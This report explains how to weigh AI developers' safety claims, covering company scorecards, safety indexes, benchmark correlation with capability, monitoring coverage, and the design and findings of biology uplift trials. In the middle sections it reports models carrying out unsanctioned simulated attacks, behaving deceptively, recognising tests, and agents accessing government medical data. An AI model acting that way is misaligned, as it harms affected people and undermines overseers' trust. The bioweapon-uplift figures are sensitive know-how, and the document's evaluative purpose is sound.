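Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores it reports can't average that much.) The next weakest was outside reporting of flaws, where the commitment was to offer rewards for finding problems. The average there was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

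Those two low scores mean different things. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, so a zero there may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. A reward scheme, however, works only if people know about it, so if a careful search doesn't find one, it probably doesn't exist.

Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but those that make no such models got full marks automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but such reports also serve as advertising. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

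The study's main limitation is that it uses only what companies chose to publish about themselves. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis, partly for fairness, so each company had some control over its own score. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. A zero therefore means "no public evidence", and some companies with low scores may have kept their word. The scores also can't show whether signing changed anything, because a company may already have been doing the same work. In effect, the study measures how far outsiders could check the promises at the end of 2024, and they couldn't do so for nearly half of the indicators.

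### What company ratings reward

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 with evidence up to 3 June, uses 37 indicators to rate nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable AI), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the areas they knew best, and they could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

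Anthropic scored 2.66 in the index, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The other five companies scored below 1. Small differences in score don't mean much. The index lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its tables and a C+ in its text.

A company can improve its grade without making any model safer. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing depend on whether the company has filed a report under a G7 scheme, signed the European Union's code of practice, joined the commitments made in Seoul in 2024, answered the institute's own survey, or endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That statement is a position on policy, and a careful company could reject it. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, so a company that went from a D to a B there by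 publishing and signing more would gain a third of a point overall, about the difference between a C and a C+. The three leading companies all got their best grades in information sharing.

Reviewers also gave some credit on safety frameworks to four companies that had none, because the companies had signed commitments. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference."

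The index rewards disclosure, which has value of its own, but its reviewers also marked companies down for their conduct. Meta lost credit for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it, and xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. xAI also stopped answering the survey this year and fell from fourth place to seventh, but its other problems make it impossible to tell how much not answering contributed to the fall.

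The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A high grade therefore shows that a company has described good practices more fully than its competitors. The grades for single areas, and the reviewers' comments on them, are more informative than the overall ranking. Anthropic, for instance, came first overall but got only a D+ for existential safety.

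### Safety or general ability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. When a developer reports a better score on a safety benchmark, the gain may come from its safety work, or the model may just have become more capable overall. To distinguish the two, *Safetywashing* (2024) proposed giving each of several dozen models a general capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measuring how closely the models' safety benchmark scores correlate with it.

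*Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with both capability and the amount of computing power used in training. A correlation of 1 between safety scores and capability means that they always rise together, and 0 means that they show no such relation. For an ordinary linear correlation, the square gives the share of the variation in safety scores associated with capability. At 0.9, this share is 81%, which leaves 19% for everything else, including safety work and chance.

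When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general ability, a rising score is poor evidence of safety work. A developer that wants credit for such work should compare its model with others of similar ability. If a new model scores 82 where the previous one scored 67, but models of its general ability typically score 80, only two of the fifteen points need an explanation other than greater general ability.

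A safety benchmark may still be useful if its scores correlate with general capability. A chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers about medicines is safer for patients, even if the improvement came only from greater capability. The correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement, since the companies with the strongest models may also have the largest safety teams. A low correlation proves little by itself, because a badly made test with random results would also have one.

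More recent tests point the other way. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. Jackson recounts that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 was more prone to deception than its predecessors. A developer can't do well on tests like these just by building a stronger model, so a good result is better evidence of its safety work.

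These tests also have problems. A stronger model may attack more often partly because it can, so testers need to count attempts separately from successes. GPT-6 Astra also often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. The institute still found the behaviour concerning because the model was uncertain about this and also attacked targets it had described as real.

The Future of Life Institute, which includes four sets of safety benchmarks in its grades, now advises readers to treat the scores as a floor. One of its reviewers argued that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides, involve models that are too agreeable. A benchmark that rewards a model for doing what its user wants could score such behaviour as a success.

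### Every place where the model runs

OpenAI could truthfully have said "We monitor our models" both before and after it expanded its monitoring. In August it admitted that it had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Since then it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. From 7 August it added all other use of Astra with tools. The rules still exclude weaker models and work without tools, which is defensible because a model without tools has fewer ways to cause damage.

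A reader should ask for a list of the places where a safeguard applies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Contractors and business customers may need separate entries. A safeguard can work well wherever a company has switched it on and still not cover a route that nobody thought of, as with the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

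The timing of outside testing also matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. Penalizing OpenAI for this disclosure could be unfair, since the companies that said nothing may have done the same or worse.

### Errors and corrections

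OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a public change log, and Anthropic publishes redlined versions of its policy, so readers can see what each company changed and when. This disclosure is useful but minimal. A developer gives stronger evidence of substance when it admits that an earlier safeguard was inadequate, as OpenAI did with its monitoring, or changes a conclusion because of an error, as Anthropic did when it raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons.

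Companies are often slower to disclose harm to other people than to correct their own documents. Jackson reports that after OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. A change log doesn't help much with such delays, because the people affected need to know before the next edition of a document. For any correction, a reader can ask who found the error, how long the developer knew about it before telling anyone, and whether the developer changed anything besides the text. In August OpenAI promised a technical report within weeks on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and the deadline makes that promise easy to check.

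## How an uplift study is designed

The strongest evidence of uplift comes from randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which researchers randomly assign participants to a model group or a control group. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't, so a researcher who simply compared the two would attribute the effect of that difference to the model.

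### What an uplift figure measures

Let p₁ be the share of participants who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it. Researchers report uplift in two ways:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

A large ratio can come from a small difference. Suppose a model raises beginners' success rate at a very hard task from 0.1% to 0.5%. The ratio is 5, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points, or four more successes per 1,000 people. If the model raises the success rate at an easier task from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, but there are 200 more successes per 1,000 people. A claim such as "five times more likely" therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know p₀, the success rate without the model.

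The control group's success rate also limits the ratio. If a quarter of the control group succeeds, no model can reach a ratio above 4. Anthropic ran into this limit in 2025 when it tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped small groups write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside graders marked the plans. Anthropic regarded a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk and 2.8 or less as acceptable, but the control group's average mark was 25%, so a ratio of 5 was impossible. (Anthropic had an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the groups' average marks, it was impossible too, since the model could add at most 75 percentage points.) The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of about 2.5, and Anthropic decided this was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

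The groups had only eight to ten people each, and Anthropic put a margin of 13 points on each average. Moving the two averages by 13 points in opposite directions gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3. The average marks also don't measure how many participants succeeded, and all participants, including those who had the model, made critical errors.

An uplift figure holds only for a particular group, task, time limit, model and comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that reviewers restate each finding as one sentence that names all of these, along with the size of the effect and its uncertainty. A claim that can't be restated this way probably goes further than the study supports. The exercise would also catch confusion over the word "uplift", which OpenAI has used for a model's improvement from one version to the next rather than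 for a change in people's performance.

### Choices that change the answer

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Many of the difficulties it describes also came up in a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In that trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 beginners had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus.

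Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use stand-ins. Most of the participants in Active Site's study were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Students paid by the hour may give up sooner than terrorists would, but they may also have more aptitude for science. Results for beginners also don't carry over to experts. Experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, which makes the model more useful to them, but they also have less to learn from it.

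*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests on one of its newest models, notes that the human testing may have involved fewer than ten experts. Anthropic's revised threshold also calls for a different kind of study. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company accepts that its models may give significant uplift to people who want to build new weapons, but does not accept that they can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A trial in which two groups differ only in access to the model measures how much the model helps. To measure whether it can substitute for an expert, researchers would have to compare a team that has the model but no expert with a team that has an expert but no model.

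The control group raises a similar problem. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative, but search engines now answer many questions with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, describes attempts to limit control groups to "2023 level online resources", and Hong and colleagues blocked all the AI tools they knew of. These limits make the comparison cleaner, but they leave the control group without tools that people now have.

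Researchers can instead give the control group an older model, which shows what the new one adds. But comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a large total change. If the success rate is 5% without AI and then 8%, 12% and 18% with three successive models, no step increases the rate by more than 60%, yet the final rate is more than triple the original. A trial with three groups (internet, older model, new model) would measure both the gain over the older model and the gain over the internet alone, but it needs 50% more participants.

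Control participants can also cheat by using a chatbot at home, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is. This is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest letting participants admit to cheating after the study without a penalty. Four of Active Site's 76 control participants reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Bonuses for success imitate a real attacker's motivation, but they also give the control group more reason to cheat.

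Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, which is the right choice for finding out what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. A trial with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user gets. That is also worth knowing, but a developer who uses the result to estimate risk can't then lower the estimate to account for the safeguards, because that would count them twice.

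Practice with AI also matters. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of general chatbot training before the researchers assigned the groups, but 40% of the group given access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. However, people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked. One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI now, while a company deciding on a release wants to know how well they will use it over the next few years. The models can also change during a trial. Active Site's participants got access to GPT-5 six weeks in, so the result applies to the best models of that summer rather than to any single model.

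For safety, researchers replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Leaving out the work of obtaining them makes success more likely in both groups. It could raise or lower the measured uplift, depending on whether the model helps more with the stages left in or with those left out.

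The task must also be hard enough, because little uplift can show up if most people succeed without the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which three of the five control participants completed the whole task within two attempts. But if the task is so hard that almost everyone fails, the result depends largely on chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with about 76 people per group and 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

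Researchers can get more information from the same people by scoring each step separately. This shows where the model helps, and an analysis that pools the steps can detect an effect that a count of finishers would miss. Small gains also matter because they compound. If the success rate at each of three independent steps rises from 40% to 50%, the rate for completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%. But better progress is weaker evidence of danger than more finishers, because someone who gets further and still fails has not made anything. The Los Alamos team recommends letting people attempt each step even if they failed the one before. In Active Site's trial, some tasks opened only after success at an earlier one, which makes the figures for single tasks harder to interpret.

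Graders who know which group produced a result may be biased when they mark it. Hong and colleagues had two coordinators collect samples under code names and mix the groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Many of the outcomes were instrument readings, which leave little room for judgement. Written plans are harder to grade fairly, because fluent prose can earn marks that the content doesn't deserve. Blind grading can't remove every bias, because participants always know whether they have the model, and those who expect it to help may work harder or check its answers less carefully.

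With five tasks and several ways of counting success, a researcher could find a comparison to support almost any conclusion. Preregistration limits this by requiring researchers to file their main outcome and planned analysis before they see the results. Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. They later changed the statistical test and lowered the pass mark for one task, but they made both changes before they knew who had been in which group, and they disclosed them. In a companion survey, specialists and people with a strong record of prediction forecast that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would finish. Such forecasts make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

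### What "no significant difference" means

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A study's power is its probability of finding a significant difference when the model has a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without the model and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Only five of the 76 control participants (6.6%) finished.

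The number of people needed per group is roughly

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

For the usual two-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. Their sum squared is about 7.85. If the model doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the term in square brackets is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436, so n is about 318 people per group. With 76 people per group, p₁ would have to be about 22%, more than three times the control rate, to give the same power.

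| Test, at 80% power | Smallest p₁ that 76 per group can detect | People per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, two-sided | 22% | 318 |
| 5%, one-sided | 20% | 250 |
| 0.5%, two-sided | 28% | 539 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and an exact method that needs somewhat more people than these approximations. They calculated afterwards that their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, here a rise to about 12%, so it would have missed such an effect nearly two times out of three. If the forecasts of 12% and 27% had been exactly right, the trial would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of finding no significant difference.

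"No significant difference" therefore means that the study couldn't distinguish the model's effect from zero, not that the effect was zero. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is more informative. For the ratio in this trial, it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is evidence against a fourfold uplift but leaves a doubling quite possible. To argue that a model adds little, researchers should say in advance how much uplift would matter and then show that the interval stays below it. At a control rate of 6.6%, ruling out a rise of more than five percentage points would take about 305 people per group, assuming the model made no difference.

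*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims about the effects of AI, to avoid false alarms that set a bad precedent. This caution is sensible in most sciences, but in a test for danger, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and a stricter test makes that more likely unless the study is much larger. The Los Alamos team would abandon significance tests because they think people and circumstances vary too much. They want researchers to record in detail how participants use the model and where it misleads them. Such records are valuable for designing safeguards, but they don't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is the question developers usually cite these studies to answer.

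### Why developers use question sets instead

Few developers run human trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running one. Most developers rely on benchmarks, which they can rerun on every new model without recruiting participants.

For some years, scoring models on laboratory questions was a reasonable shortcut. A model that answers much worse than experts do is unlikely to turn a beginner into an expert, so a low score was fairly good evidence of safety. A high score is weaker evidence of danger. Active Site compares it to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't show that someone can drive. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that the tests arguably miss important physical obstacles, and that trials with people doing physical work are probably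 needed to settle the matter.

Benchmarks stopped being reassuring once models outscored experts. Specialists averaged 22.1% on one virology test, and Anthropic used that figure as its threshold. An earlier, weaker model had already exceeded the threshold by the time Anthropic tested Opus 4, and the company declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

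A low score on a newer, harder test is reassuring only if the tester tried hard enough to get a high one. In a design task that Anthropic gave to Mythos 5.1, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), worth about $50. According to the outside review of those tests, the humans had an estimated two to ten times more resources.

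Human trials also differ in what they measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with models outperformed even experts on work done at a computer. Such a trial is quicker than one in a laboratory, but it doesn't test manual skill, which much of the disagreement is about.

### What a trial costs, and when the answer arrives

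The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. In a post for METR, one of its organisers wrote that money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a study well, since two well-known biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A trial large enough to detect a doubling would need 636 participants. At the same average cost per person, it would cost about $7.9 million, though the real figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

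Timing is the harder problem because companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks between finishing training and planning a release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, six months after the last session. No company could have waited for the paper before releasing the models it covers.

METR's post proposes running large trials on a regular schedule, perhaps twice a year, while companies keep using benchmarks for each release. One trial could test several models and show whether benchmark scores still correspond to what people can do. If it found more uplift than expected, the companies would tighten their safeguards. The Los Alamos team also thinks a trial for every release is unworkable, and suggests using large trials to find exactly where models help people, then building new benchmarks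 around those points.

The proposal in METR's post depends on releases being reversible. A company can add a classifier to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Even changing a model only partly reverses its release, because anyone who learned a technique in the meantime still knows it. The proposal also excludes cases where the possible harm between trials is intolerably high or the next trial is too far off. METR urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they're needed, since recent classifiers probably took months to develop.

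### From uplift to risk

Uplift becomes a risk only when somebody uses it to do harm. Without safeguards, the earlier formula for misuse risk shrinks to the number of people who try each year, times what the model adds to their chance of success, times the harm from one success:

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Suppose that 50 people try each year, that a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that one success would kill 10,000 people. Expected deaths rise from 500 a year to 2,500. If only five people try, expected deaths rise from 50 a year to 250. The ratio is 5 in both cases, but the model causes ten times as many additional deaths in the first, and researchers cannot distinguish the two cases with an uplift trial.

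The chance of success in this formula also differs from the success rate in a trial, because an attacker has to obtain materials and avoid the police as well as do the laboratory work. If a model raises success in the laboratory from 5% to 15% and success at everything else from 10% to 20%, the overall chance rises sixfold, from 0.5% to 3%. A trial of the laboratory work would show only a threefold rise. If the model helps only in the laboratory, the overall chance rises to 1.5%.

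Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a longer version of this product for attacks by individuals or very small groups. The six factors are the number of people with the education and money needed, their success in the laboratory, their success at the rest of the operation, the share who would try, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Righetti, who also helped design the Active Site trial, based the estimates on past cases, surveys and interviews.

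Righetti modelled what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make a dangerous virus in the laboratory and also helped attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the estimated chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, adding about 12,000 expected deaths annually. The higher estimate ranges from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but they were judging many of the same uncertain inputs. Experts disagree most about laboratory success and how many people would try, and trials can help measure only the first.

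Researchers can at least use such a model to work out how large a trial has to be. If a rise of ten percentage points is enough to matter, a trial should be able to detect it. At a control rate of 6.6%, the two-sided test needs about 157 people per group to have 80% power. With 76 per group, the chance of detecting the rise is about 50%.

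## What biology uplift studies have found

In early 2024, OpenAI and the American research institute RAND each published a controlled study of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Neither found a statistically significant benefit. RAND's 36 participants included experts, students and novices. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with another scored slightly higher. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

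RAND's participants used the public versions of the models and ran into refusals, so the result reflects the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. OpenAI used a research version that refused less often. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and the participants only wrote plans.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Later studies tested beginners in real laboratories. In the Los Alamos pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to complete a common genetic experiment with bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people in the model group and one in the control group finished on the first attempt. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

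The results after a second attempt are less clear. Four of the five people with the model had finished by then. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three people in the control group had finished, but it also describes one success on the first attempt and one on the second, which makes two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so some participants in both groups may have finished only because of that help.

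The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. They first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

The Active Site trial had fifteen times as many participants. Hong and colleagues found that four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about three times in four.

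The separate tasks look a little better for the models, as these success rates from Active Site show:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

Growing cells is the only task with fairly strong evidence of uplift. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks this way, and four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result by chance nearly one time in five.

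Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they decided to do after seeing the results. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI access helps at all at about 86%.

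For the three core tasks together, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the method also uses data from tasks that many people completed, such as growing cells. This is reasonable if a model that helps with those tasks also helps with ones that few people complete. The trial had too few finishers to test that assumption.

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who gets far into a task counts as a success at every earlier step, so a small lead at the start can carry over to later steps. An analysis that allows for this gives probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that people with models got further.

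The averages may also obscure how much the models helped the most successful participants. These people matter most for risk, because a would-be attacker who makes progress is more likely to resemble them than the typical participant. All three tasks were completed by 6.6% of the control group and 5.2% of the model group. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about 2% and 3% would have completed even those two tasks, so the same few people evidently did well at everything. Only nine people completed all three, which is too few to tell how much the models helped such people.

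### Beginners at a computer

Studies of tasks done on a computer have found much larger gains. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program typically did one longer task each, either with or without models.

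The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is a large gain, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the virology test that Anthropic also uses, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the 25.3% of novices with models. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI.

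Models alone often did better than novices who used them. In molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, about twice as much as novices with models. The novices evidently rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. More than four in five tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that test posted online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

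One of the eight task sets, a long virology design task, showed no uplift: novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the paper the task was based on. If so, much of a model's value on such tasks may come from finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

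Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. However, the study provides little evidence about safeguard classifiers, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model with which Anthropic introduced its stricter classifiers.

### Developers' trials with experts

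Anthropic has run several trials with trained biologists, all of them on planning and design. Biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. In a 33-person trial reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those without, a significant difference and a ratio of 1.73. Graders didn't consider any of the plans fully viable.

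In 2025, the ratio for Claude Opus 4 had been about 2.5. The ratios fell from one model to the next even as the models improved. This doesn't mean the danger fell, because the tasks and participants were different, and a control average of 0.37 limits the ratio to 2.7.

In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by having five teams of three develop plans for a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

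Participants' own reports are weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how well they have done with a model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with access to models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. Opinions of the models' usefulness also changed during the Active Site trial. By the eighth week, people with models thought them less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without models had become more convinced that models would have helped.

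Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could replace scarce specialists came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent graders ranked two of the generalist teams above all three specialist teams, and Anthropic suggested that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

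The graders also estimated that teams without AI would have needed 72.5 working days on average. At eight hours a day, that is about 36 times as long. The graders had seen the finished plans when they made this estimate, and the exercise had no team without the model to test it against.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan. Five teams are too few to distinguish a modest specialist advantage from none. Specialists still noticed things the generalists missed, including a drawback of one design that the model hadn't mentioned. In the September card, Anthropic also notes that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

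The same card reports ratings by individual experts on a scale from 0 to 4. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Their disagreement shows how much such ratings depend on who gives them. No expert has yet given a model a 4.

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. The trials make this believable for analysis and planning, but they didn't test whether anyone could carry out the plans. Published laboratory trials have used beginners, and none seems to have tested experienced biologists.

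### Why the gains shrink in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues tested novices with many of the same mid-2025 models but got very different results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes this as a sign that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The headline figures can't be compared directly, because Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio and Hong and colleagues' laboratory study reports a ratio of success rates. If 5% of the control group succeeded, Zhang and colleagues' interval would convert to a ratio of success rates between about 2.4 and 5.3. Hong and colleagues' interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, barely overlaps with that range, so the difference is probably real.

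This limits two of the usual explanations, low statistical power and the age of the models. Low power can explain why the laboratory trial found no significant effect, but the upper end of the pooled estimate is still 2.62, near the bottom of the range for computer work. The two studies used similar models, so the models' age can't explain the gap between them. Their age may still explain why the uplift in the laboratory was small in absolute terms, and newer models may do better.

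The most popular explanation is that participants lacked hands-on skill. Written advice can't easily teach someone what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation. Beginners also struggled more than experts expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions before the results were out. The median virologist expected 30% of the control group and 40% of the model group to finish all three core tasks. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, expected 8% and 16%, which was much closer to the results.

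But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit the explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half the control group managed it, and the models seemed to help most there. The models didn't help with assembling DNA, which begins with analysis at a computer. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers for that part of the work.

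Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much the wrong answers had affected the results. Sixty people in the model group had requested materials for the DNA task, but many had requested both right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, and because only 12 completed the task, most had seemed to fail at the bench.

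Among the 29 people who got the analysis right, the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). This may overestimate the rate for beginners in general, because these people were probably more able to begin with. Even with the right materials and method, 17 of the 29 failed, so hands-on work remained a serious obstacle.

The new count allows a rough estimate of what better advice could have done. If all 60 had started correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with the actual 16% and the control group's 18%. This estimate is optimistic, but it shows that errors in the advice could have hidden a substantial effect on this task.

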